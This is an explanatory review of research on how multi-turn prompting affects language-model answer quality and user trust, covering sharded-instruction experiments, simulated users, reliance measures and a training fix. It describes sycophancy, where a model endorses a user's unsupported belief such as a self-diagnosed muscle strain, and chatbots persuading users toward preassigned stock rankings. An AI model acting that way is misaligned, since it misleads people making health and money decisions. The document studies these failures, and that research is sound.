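# Single-turn and multi-turn prompting in decisions made with a language model: effects on answer quality and user trust

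## What a turn is, and how answer quality and trust are measured

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Many people now use chatbots built on such models to help make decisions about health, money or work. A turn here means one user message and the model's reply to it. In single-turn prompting, a person puts the whole request in one message and uses the first reply. In multi-turn prompting, a person reaches an answer over two or more turns, with the earlier ones still visible to the model. Researchers have compared the two on how good the answers are and how far people trust and follow them, and the results depend heavily on what the extra turns contain.

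A woman with a sore calf wants to know whether she needs a doctor. She could put everything in one message: the pain is in one leg, it began two days ago, the calf is swollen and warm, she went running on Sunday, and she took a long flight last week. Swelling in one leg after a long flight can mean a blood clot, so a good reply would tell her to get it examined promptly. She could instead begin by mentioning only the pain, and the model suggests a strained muscle and rest. Her second message mentions the run, which is consistent with a strain. In the third she asks whether the model is sure, and in the fourth she says she thinks it is a pulled muscle and would rather not lose a day at a clinic. She doesn't mention the swelling and the flight until the fifth. The conversation then contains every fact from the single message, plus four earlier replies from the model, most of them about muscles.

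Chatbots do badly on questions about symptoms or about a condition and its care. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 15,555 health conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found high risk in 33–48% of these queries, compared with 8–12% of queries for general health information.

### How earlier turns reach the next reply

A chat model does not form a running impression of the person between messages. Each time the user writes, the software passes the model its context, meaning all the text the model reads before it replies, including earlier turns and any stored notes about the user. The model generates a reply from that text, and the reply joins the context for the next turn. (Services usually save some of the intermediate computation to avoid repeating it, but the reply still depends on the whole text.)

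*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on multi-turn use, describes each model reply with a conditional probability. Let $q_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ the model's reply. The history before that reply is $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_t)$, and the model draws its reply from $\pi(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, where $z_t$ is any additional input, such as retrieved documents or stored memory. Single-turn prompting is the case $t = 1$, where the history contains only the user's first message.

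The replies $r_1$ to $r_{t-1}$ matter because they add the model's earlier guesses to the context. At turn five, the context contains the facts about the flight, the model's guess of "Probably a strain", which it made from one line of information, and the woman's opinion that she has pulled a muscle. Chat formats label who wrote each message, but not whether a statement is an established fact, a guess or a wish. Context also has a maximum length. When a conversation exceeds it, the software has to cut, summarise or selectively retrieve the earlier text, and a detail from the first message may remain only as a line in a summary or be lost.

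### Four things that extra turns can bring

Extra turns can add missing information, a request to revise, pressure or suggestions from the user, and argument from the model, but studies often treat the number of turns as a single variable. The calf conversation could include all of these.

The most common reason to continue a conversation is missing information. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) points out that patients rarely supply every relevant detail at the start, partly because they do not know which details are relevant. The same thing happens outside medicine. In a constructed example from *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a shopper asks for a light travel laptop, then adds a $900 limit and Linux support, then writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message means little without the earlier ones. Tannenbaum, who works for the company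 Aiso, used keyword rules to look for nine kinds of content, such as a budget, a location or a comparison, in 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research collection. The final message left out at least one kind that had appeared earlier in 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, and it introduced a new kind in 17.9% and 19.3%, respectively. The rules catch only explicit wording, so the true shares are probably higher.

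Asking a model "Are you sure?" adds no facts. It gives the model another attempt with its first answer in view, which may lead it to correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. Such requests seem to be uncommon in everyday use. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 recruited participants bring their own tasks to a chatbot, then sorted their messages by how each related to the one before. Of these messages, 57.0% extended or deepened the existing task, 12.5% opened a new one, and only 2.9% asked for another try or a revision. Participants had ten minutes per task, which may have discouraged them from refining answers.

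Users also push the model by stating an opinion, objecting to a reply, or asking a question that presupposes its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to a checkable claim or recommendation by a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. This figure excludes users who read the answer and left without replying.

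Over several turns, a chatbot can elaborate, respond to objections and restate its recommendation, which can persuade the user without changing the answer. If the woman with the sore calf resists going to a clinic, the model may persuade her to go by explaining why swelling in only one leg is worrying. If the model had concluded that she had strained a muscle, it could argue just as fluently and persuade her not to go.

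### Sycophancy and warranted updates

When a user pushes back, a model has to judge whether to change its answer. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence supports. A warranted update is a change of answer justified by new evidence or a sound argument. The two can look identical in a transcript because the model changes its position after a user's message in both cases, so telling them apart depends on what the user wrote. Suppose the model has advised the woman to see a doctor, and she replies that she is certain it is only a muscle. She has given almost no reason to believe this, so endorsing rest now would be sycophantic. If she replies that a doctor scanned her leg this morning and found no clot, the model should change its advice.

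Many real messages mix opinion with evidence. "I get this exact pain after every long run" does both, and it probably deserves some weight. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity by choosing questions with known answers and having the user object without giving reasons, so that any switch away from a correct answer counts as an error. But a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on that test and be useless to someone who first remembers to mention a flight in message five, so a sound test also needs cases in which the user is right. Users can also apply pressure without arguing. Paruchuri and colleagues identify leading questions in real health conversations as something that can induce sycophancy.

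### Why the information has to stay constant

If the five-message conversation produces better advice than a single message that mentions only the pain, the likely reason is that the conversation also includes the swelling and the flight. The woman could have gotten the same benefit by including them in her first message. To measure the effect of the turns themselves, a researcher has to supply the same facts in both formats and vary only whether they arrive all at once or over several turns. Experiments with sharded instructions do this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces and revealing one per turn.

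Many studies do not isolate the effect of earlier turns on answers, often for good reasons. Logs of real conversations cannot isolate it, because users decide how long to talk, and a hard problem may keep them talking longer. Tannenbaum states that his counts do not estimate this effect, which would require rerunning each final message with and without the earlier turns.

Scores from tests of live dialogue mix two skills, drawing out facts and using them. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, where the researcher fixes the transcript in advance, from interactive tasks, where the model's reply affects what it learns next. In an interactive medical test, a model learns about a patient's recent flight only if it asks about travel. Asking well is part of a doctor's skill, so this is fair to measure, but the score is little help in judging whether the patient would have done better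 with one complete message.

### Answers, decisions, trust and reliance

Two of the outcomes are whether the model's answer is correct and whether the person's final decision is correct. The model's answer is correct if it matches a known right answer, such as a diagnosis that clinicians have confirmed. One outcome can be right while the other is wrong, as happened in the Oxford medical trial with members of the public, because a person may omit a key fact, misread good advice or sensibly ignore bad advice.

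The other outcomes are trust and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude to the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the model's advice, and researchers measure it by whether the person's decision moves towards that advice. Overreliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and the opposite error is rejecting correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that a raw reliance score is therefore ambiguous. People who accept everything from an accurate system will score well without judging any of its advice.

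Researchers commonly measure reliance with a before-and-after design, in which participants give an answer, receive advice, and then give a final answer. The initial answer is needed to show whether the advice changed anything, since someone who is advised to see a doctor may already have meant to. When answers are numerical, researchers can also measure the size of the change. If the woman puts the chance of a clot at 10%, the model's estimate is 50%, and her final answer is 40%, she has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points towards the advice, or three quarters of the way. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used a sequential protocol of this general kind. However, asking people twice may itself prompt them to reconsider, so a careful study needs a comparison group.

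Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, apply the design to a decision with no single right answer. They had 240 participants rank three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with a chatbot that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then rank them again. For some participants, the chatbot tailored its arguments to their demographic details and values. This personalization raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking. The researchers detected no difference on seven ratings of the chatbot, including its correctness and two forms of trust, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. The experiment did not vary the number of turns, and because every ranking was defensible, it can show reliance but not overreliance.

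Reliance can rise while reported trust stays flat partly because people rely on what is available. In interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found that trust followed perceived competence and reliability, while reliance followed convenience, anonymity and the social discomfort of asking a person. One student thought AI was terrible at maths but still used it at two in the morning, when nobody else was awake to ask. It also seems plausible that a good argument changes how someone sees the options without changing how they see the adviser, which would fit the stock experiment.

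Trust scores are still some evidence of how much people rely on an AI, but they are a poor replacement for measuring reliance directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between scores on a trust scale and following the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement with the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), ratings mostly matched behaviour too, but participants who rated one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability still followed its advice in 61% of final trials.

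### Real conversations and simulated users

Most real conversations are short. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, the average is 2.52 turns. About 41% of the conversations go past one turn, and 3.7% go past ten. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of only 1.61 for a later, larger release of WildChat. This drop is probably weak evidence about ordinary users, because *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that heavy users dominate WildChat and that its later data contain many near-identical templated prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson's own sample from Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, with 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, works out to about 2.3 turns per conversation.

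*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) gives a newer figure of roughly 2.8 prompts per conversation, based on over 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini in about 395,000 conversations from July to October 2025. The researchers split long sessions by topic, so whole sessions were longer on average. Some conversations are also much longer than the average. Among the 11,000 health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected, 55% had a single turn and 18% had four or more. The five-message calf conversation is longer than most, but not exceptionally long.

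Many experiments use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person, because recruiting people to hold thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive. The researcher can give the simulated user the same facts on every run, instruct it to reveal them on a schedule or to object at a set point, and repeat the conversation with dozens of models. Few methods work better for isolating the effect of one scripted change on a model's answers. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in multi-turn evaluation.

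Simulated users behave less like real people than that conclusion might suggest. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave their information too early. When the chatbot made mistakes, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. All of this inflated the chatbot's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Its simulators made the chatbot look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones, so no simple correction will fix the scores. Simulated customers also wrote more in the customer-service data of *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), with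 a median of 111 words over six turns, compared with 19 words over three turns for real customers.

These faults affect comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn prompting. If a simulated patient mentions the swelling and the flight in the opening message, researchers can't see how leaving them out would affect the answer. They also can't see the effect of pressure if the simulated patient never insists on a point. Simulators are weakest on trust and reliance. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators consistently rated conversations more favourably than people did, and a simulated patient has no real symptoms to worry about or clinic visit to delay.

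## The same task given at once or in pieces

Simulated users are better suited to the narrower question of whether a model does worse when the same facts reach it over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 600 instructions, both whole and split into pieces sent one per turn. The models scored far lower with the pieces, even though the pieces together contained everything in the original instruction.

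### Three ways to deliver one instruction

The instructions came from public tests and covered six tasks: writing a Python function, querying a database, issuing commands to software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning a table, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. Answers to the first four tasks score 100 if right and 0 if wrong, while captions and summaries can score anywhere from 0 to 100. The models came from eight developers and ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available in spring 2025.

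A language model proposed how to split each instruction, and the researchers checked and edited the result. The first piece always states the goal, and each later piece adds one detail. The researchers then ran every model ten times on each instruction in three settings, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. In the FULL setting, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In CONCAT, it gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. In SHARDED, it gets at most one piece per turn and replies each time.

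GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, plays the user in SHARDED. It has all the pieces and picks the one that best fits the conversation, so if the model being tested asks a sensible question, it should get the relevant piece next. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers correctly or the pieces run out. In a revised version under the same title, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain that a conversation's score is the score of its best answer. This favours SHARDED, since an instruction in five pieces allows up to five attempts and a single message allows one.

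CONCAT controls for rewording, since splitting an instruction can also make it vaguer or leave something out. The models averaged about 95% of their FULL scores on the bulleted list, which would be unlikely if rewording were the cause of the low scores. The scores were this close partly because the researchers discarded any instruction whose reassembled pieces scored below 80% of the original in a preliminary check. If anything, this makes the control stronger, since the remaining instructions could be reworded without a large drop in scores. Three of the weaker models lost 8–14% on the bulleted list, so rewording probably explains a little of their loss when the instructions came in pieces.

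### The snowball problem, turn by turn

One of the maths problems concerns Jay, who is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. The split version has five pieces:

| Turn | What the user reveals | What the facts so far support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jay wants to know when he will be ready for the fight | Nothing to calculate yet |
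| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Still nothing |
| 3 | He makes 20 an hour | A rate, but no target |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 8 melt an hour, which leaves 12, so 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours |

The calculation is easy for a model that waits until turn five to answer. At turn four, however, the facts support a complete and plausible answer of 3 hours, and a model that gives this answer may later adjust it instead of starting again. It might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and add 1.2 hours for Jay to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. In the FULL setting, the model reads about the melting before it calculates anything.

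### Measuring the best runs and the spread

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. For $N$ runs of one instruction with scores $S_1$ to $S_N$, Laban and colleagues calculate three numbers:

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

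$\bar{P}$ is the average score. $A$ is aptitude, the model's score in its best runs. $U$ is unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs.

Suppose a model captions the same table ten times, each time from one complete message, and scores 80 twice and 90 eight times. Its average is 88, its aptitude is 90, and its unreliability is 90 − 80 = 10. Now suppose it receives the same information in pieces and scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90. Its average falls to 61 and its unreliability rises to 90 − 20 = 70, but its aptitude is still 90. The model's best captions are as good as before, but a user who tries only once has a good chance of getting a poor one.

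With ten runs per problem, these measures are coarse on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability on that problem. If its successes fell from ten to three, its aptitude would stay the same and only its unreliability would change. Stable aptitude on these tasks therefore means only that the model still succeeds some of the time.

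### How much the models lost

Every model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL on every task, except that Cohere's Command-A captioned tables about equally well in both settings (27.7 points in FULL and 27.9 in SHARDED). The paper's introduction describes the drop in round numbers as 25 points, from 90 to 65, but the detailed results give lower averages. If all six tasks count equally, the mean falls from about 66 points to about 39. These averages are low partly because the models score poorly on captions and summaries even when given a complete message.

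The headline figure of a 39% loss is an average of relative losses, each measured as a percentage of the model's score in FULL. GPT-4o-mini's score for summaries fell by less than 8 points, from 14.9 to 7.2, which is a 52% loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for Python fell by more than 12 points, from 78.0 to 65.6, but that is only a 16% loss. Points are the better guide to how often a user will get a wrong answer. Measured in points, the largest drop was in database queries, where the average score fell from about 88 to 36, while in maths it fell from about 87 to 60.

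When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 in its best runs and 70 in its worst with complete instructions, but 71 and 20 when it received them in pieces. The stronger models were also more reliable in the single-message settings, but not in SHARDED, where the gap between best and worst runs was 44 to 63 points for every model.

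The two reasoning models in the experiment, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, did no better. DeepSeek-R1 lost 39% and o3 lost 36%. Their replies were about a third longer than those of the other models, which may have hurt their performance.

Giving one piece per turn is extreme, so the researchers also took 31 instructions with eight pieces each and merged the pieces into fewer, larger ones. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on every version from one piece to eight. Splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause a large loss. GPT-4o's worst runs fell from 81 points to 38, while its best fell only from 100 to 87. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces hardly matters once there are at least two. That seems a little too strong for GPT-4o, because its unreliability kept rising, from 49 points with two pieces to 71 with eight. These instructions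 were also more complex than average, and simpler requests might lose less when split in two.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for explanations and propose four.

The first is answering too early. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the final fifth. This fits the snowball example, although the comparison may exaggerate the effect. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is correct, so if the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the final fifth.

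Models also rely too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Their answers grew longer over SHARDED conversations, and the final ones were 20–300% longer than answers to a single message. Even correct Python code averaged 850 characters in SHARDED, compared with 668 in FULL. The extra length seems to come from old assumptions that the model built on and never removed.

A third cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In the summarising task, each turn adds new documents, and citations show which ones the model used. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. A fact that a person mentions in the second message may therefore influence the answer less than the same fact in the last message.

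The fourth is long replies. When the researchers sorted runs of the same instruction by the length of the model's replies, the fifth with the shortest replies scored higher than the fifth with the longest on five of the six tasks. For Python, the scores were 55.3 and 42.5. On the remaining task, issuing commands to tools, the runs with the shortest replies scored lowest. Longer replies probably contain more guesses about what the user wants, and the model can later treat these as if the user had said them.

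All four explanations are based on patterns in finished conversations. These patterns overlap, because a model that answers early also writes more and has more of its own text to build on. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses the same setting to measure how much of a model's later behaviour comes from its own accumulated replies.

### Restating everything in one message

If scattered information is the problem, repeating it might help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In RECAP, the conversation runs as in SHARDED, and then the user restates every piece in one last message. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier pieces with each new one.

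| Setting | What the user sends | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction, once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT | All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| SHARDED | One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| SNOWBALL | One new piece per turn, with all earlier ones repeated | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| RECAP | One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

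For GPT-4o, RECAP recovers about half of the loss from FULL to SHARDED, and SNOWBALL recovers about a fifth. RECAP's final message also gives it an advantage by telling the model that its earlier solutions were wrong, which a real user might not be able to do.

Comparing RECAP with CONCAT is most useful for deciding what to do with a conversation that has gone badly. In both, the model reads every piece in one message. In RECAP that message comes after several turns of the model's own attempts, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than in CONCAT. The earlier turns seem to hurt performance even after the user has restated everything.

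Laban and colleagues therefore recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in a single message. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new conversation. They did not test this exact procedure. CONCAT used pieces that the researchers had checked, whereas a model that has already made mistakes could repeat them in its summary. The woman with the sore calf should read the summary before she uses it, to make sure it includes the flight and the swelling and doesn't describe her as having a strain.

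Making the model less random helps much less when instructions come in pieces. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8. In SHARDED, where the instructions came in pieces, lowering it from 1 to 0 for both the model and the simulated user cut unreliability only from 41.0 to 29.7. Some small variation remains even at zero, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

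### How far the finding holds

Mistakes by the simulated user don't explain the result. The researchers read a sample of conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the model's performance in fewer than 2%.

It is harder to tell whether the conversations resemble real ones. The simulated user always reveals everything by the end, never changes its mind and never gives up. Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations are messier and that their figures are probably underestimates. That is plausible, but some features of the design tend to make the figures too high. Most people don't give their requirements one at a time, and a person who knows about the melting can object that an answer of 3 hours ignores it. The simulated user rarely corrected the model like this and usually went on to the next piece.

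The model also gets no warning that more is coming. A person who received only the first two pieces of the snowball problem would probably ask for the rest, but chatbots often have to guess whether a short message is complete. In the revised version of the paper, the researchers tested this objection by telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its Python score rose by about 7 points, but its score on commands to tools fell by 6. The hint was mild, because it permitted questions but did not tell the model to hold back its answer. A user who writes "I'll send this in three parts, so please wait" gives a much clearer instruction.

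The loss also depends on the type of task. Laban and colleagues added a seventh task, in which the model translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and found no loss for either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. In this task, the model can add each new pair of sentences to the end of the existing translation. The researchers expect large losses when the model has to produce something new, the request has at least three parts, and each part can change the whole answer. None of their tasks involved advice about a decision, but such advice often fits this description. In the calf example, the long flight alone can change the recommendation.

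### Later models and other kinds of system

All 15 models tested are now old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave the paper one of two top awards at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, they mention concerns about its dated models but consider its method and conclusions still relevant to the best current models.

Laban and his team have since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. It shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10–20%. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new test as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the original 39% compared SHARDED with FULL. Against CONCAT, the original loss was roughly 36%.

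Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, used a different design to test whether earlier turns do any harm when the final message contains everything the model needs. They took ordinary single-message requests and placed related questions and answers before them, for a total of up to eight user messages. Another model, GPT-4.1, then judged whether each reply was better or worse than the same model's reply to the request alone. A score of 50% would mean that the earlier turns made no difference.

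GPT-5 Chat's replies won only 40.2% of these comparisons, and GPT-5.2's won 47.6%. One small open model, Qwen 3 8B, reached 53.2%, so earlier turns do not always hurt. In a second comparison, the judge compared each model's replies with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers. GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% when given the request alone and 83.5% when given the conversation before it as well. These effects are much smaller than the losses in SHARDED, as expected, since the model doesn't have to assemble the request from several messages. The design may exaggerate the effects, because the earlier replies in each conversation came from GPT-4, an older and weaker model, and because a reply that avoids repeating an earlier point may seem less complete than one that had to cover everything.

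Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they reply, and splitting a question can worsen both the search and the answer. Handa and Azad adapted the sharded test to such systems in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026). They used 750 questions that require several linked facts, ten models and seven search methods, and ran 1.5 million conversations. Accuracy fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%. Without any search, accuracy fell by 17%.

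These losses are well below 39%, probably in part because the answers are short facts. A model can replace a wrong name more easily than it can fix a wrong program. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation, so a good single-message score was a poor guide to how well a system would handle a conversation. Repeating the user's earlier messages closed nearly the whole gap for some search methods, far more than SNOWBALL did with GPT-4o alone. The results for the newest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Luna, are averaged with those of much smaller models. None of these experiments gives a separate figure for the leading models of late 2026, which may lose considerably less.

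People are likely to give information in pieces when they speak, since few dictate a complete list of requirements. Vesessook and Ruangtanusak (2026), in *SCB*, read 103 of Laban's maths problems to voice assistants. Four commercial systems scored between 5.0 and 25.3 points lower when the pieces came one at a time (SHARDED) than when they came together (CONCAT). The baseline matters, because GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% with the pieces given one at a time, which was lower than its 81.6% with the pieces combined but higher than its 70.0% on the original problems. Laban and colleagues found that rewording made little difference to most text models, but for speech it can matter as much as the extra turns, perhaps because a list of short statements is easier to follow by ear.

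A fifth system, LEGO, summarises the conversation and feeds the relevant facts back to the model at each turn. It scored 77.5% in all three settings. This suggests that restating information automatically may help, but the evidence is weak. LEGO comes from the same corporate group as the researchers, who did not test it without the summaries or report how many times they ran each problem.

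## Removing the model's earlier replies, and training it to wait

Models do well on Laban's problems when all the pieces come in one message, so the replies they write between the pieces are a likely cause of their worse results when the pieces come separately. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting the models' earlier replies and keeping everything else, in both real conversations and sharded maths problems.

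### Deleting replies from real conversations

The researchers took 200 conversations from WildChat and 150 from ShareLM, a collection that pools chats from several sources. Each conversation had five to ten turns. Three small open models and GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to every user message after the first, once using the full conversation and once using each of four shorter versions. GPT-5 then compared each reply based on a shorter version with the one based on the full conversation, judging which was better and which stayed closer to the topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

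| What the model read besides the latest message | Models that did about as well on quality | Models that did about as well on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and its reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a loose standard here, because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals. Still, the first two versions used about an eighth of the text. With summaries, the models also wrote replies about 25% shorter and were less likely to return to old questions.

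Models did worse with only the user's messages, but the removed replies came from the original chats, so other models had usually written them. Huang and colleagues also tested each model with and without its own earlier replies. Two of the three small models did better without them, while GPT-5.2 and the third small model, Qwen3-4B, still did better with them.

Deleting the model's earlier replies often does little harm because many user messages don't depend on them. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that made sense alone. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback on a reply, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and a model can often act on that feedback by starting again from the user's original request.

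### When old replies hurt and when they help

In a sharded problem, every message depends on the ones before it. Huang and colleagues ran 103 of Laban's maths problems with a short placeholder in place of each earlier reply, and the models regained only part of the accuracy they had lost. This result may understate the harm the replies do, because the placeholder version also included an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message, which is unhelpful when that message contains one fact out of six.

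One of the problems asks how much John earns by selling planks from an 80-foot tree. He can use 80% of it, he cuts that part into 4-foot logs, each log makes 5 planks, and each plank sells for $1.20. The correct answer is $96, from 64 feet of usable wood, 16 logs and 80 planks. When Qwen3-4B had been given only the tree's height, it assumed that the trunk was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated its volume. It used that volume in every later turn and arrived at 16.3 logs, 81.5 planks and $97.80. The assumed width should have cancelled out, but rounding errors changed the result. With its earlier replies removed, the same model answered $96.

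Other requests make no sense without the earlier replies. In one WildChat conversation, a user asked for citations and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Only the model's previous reply shows which reference came second. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a model would need its old replies, but its predictions were weak. Removing replies based on those predictions preserved over 99% of the performance with full history but shortened the text by only 13%.

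The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 to see how often earlier replies make later ones worse in ordinary use. It flagged 14.3% of them as harmed by something in an earlier reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 had continued with an old task or assumption after the user had changed it. In one case, a user asked for a different charting method, but the new code kept a setting that worked only with the old method.

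The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia text of the same length, and the errors disappeared in all 96 cases they tested. This suggests that the length of the conversation did not cause the errors. However, the errors were almost certain to disappear, since the random text contained no mistaken assumption about the user's task for the model to repeat. Some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with its original replies still in the conversation.

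### Tracing wrong answers back to earlier turns

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined where the errors behind wrong final answers began, using only problems that the model usually solves when it gets all the facts at once. GPT-4o read the conversations and traced roughly 70–90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The share from earlier replies was also above 70% for the stronger models GPT-5-mini and o3. These figures are approximate because they depend on GPT-4o's reading of the transcripts.

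The researchers call this attachment to earlier reasoning contextual inertia. A model's last two replies were about as similar to each other when its final answer was right as when it was wrong. So the model seems to reuse its earlier reasoning by default, which is useful when that reasoning is sound.

Models mostly keep their ability to solve the problem when they receive the facts one at a time. Their chance of a correct answer on a single try fell by more than 20% on average, but their chance of at least one correct answer in eight tries fell by less than 7%. This fits Laban's finding that models lose much more reliability than aptitude, and it means a model's own single-turn answers can be used to train it.

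### Rewarding answers that fit the complete message

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use it to make a model's last reply in a conversation more like its reply to a single complete message. Their method has five steps:

1. Split maths problems into pieces and generate conversations from them. In some, the user adds one fact per turn. In others, the user first gives the whole problem with wrong values and then corrects them.
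2. Keep the conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the correct facts in one message.
3. Have the model write eight different final replies to each conversation.
4. Give each reply 1 point if its answer is correct, plus a small bonus if the original model would have been likely to write the same reply to the complete message.
5. Make the replies that score above the group's average more likely.

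The bonus is the single-turn anchor. For a reply made of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the total reward is

$$R = R_v + \frac{1}{8}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(m_t \mid \text{complete message}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}$$

$R_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $m_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. The expression in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a reply doesn't score lower just for being long. The bonus can't exceed 1/8, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one.

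The bonus discourages the model from relying on details it made up earlier. In one test problem, John has two two-hour physical therapy sessions a week for six weeks, at $125 an hour, so he pays $3,000 for 24 hours. In an earlier reply, the model had made up an insurance policy that covered 80% of the cost, and it then answered $600. The complete message doesn't mention insurance, so the original model would be unlikely to bring it up when given that message, and a reply that did would earn a smaller bonus. After training, the model read the same conversation, including the invented policy, and answered $3,000.

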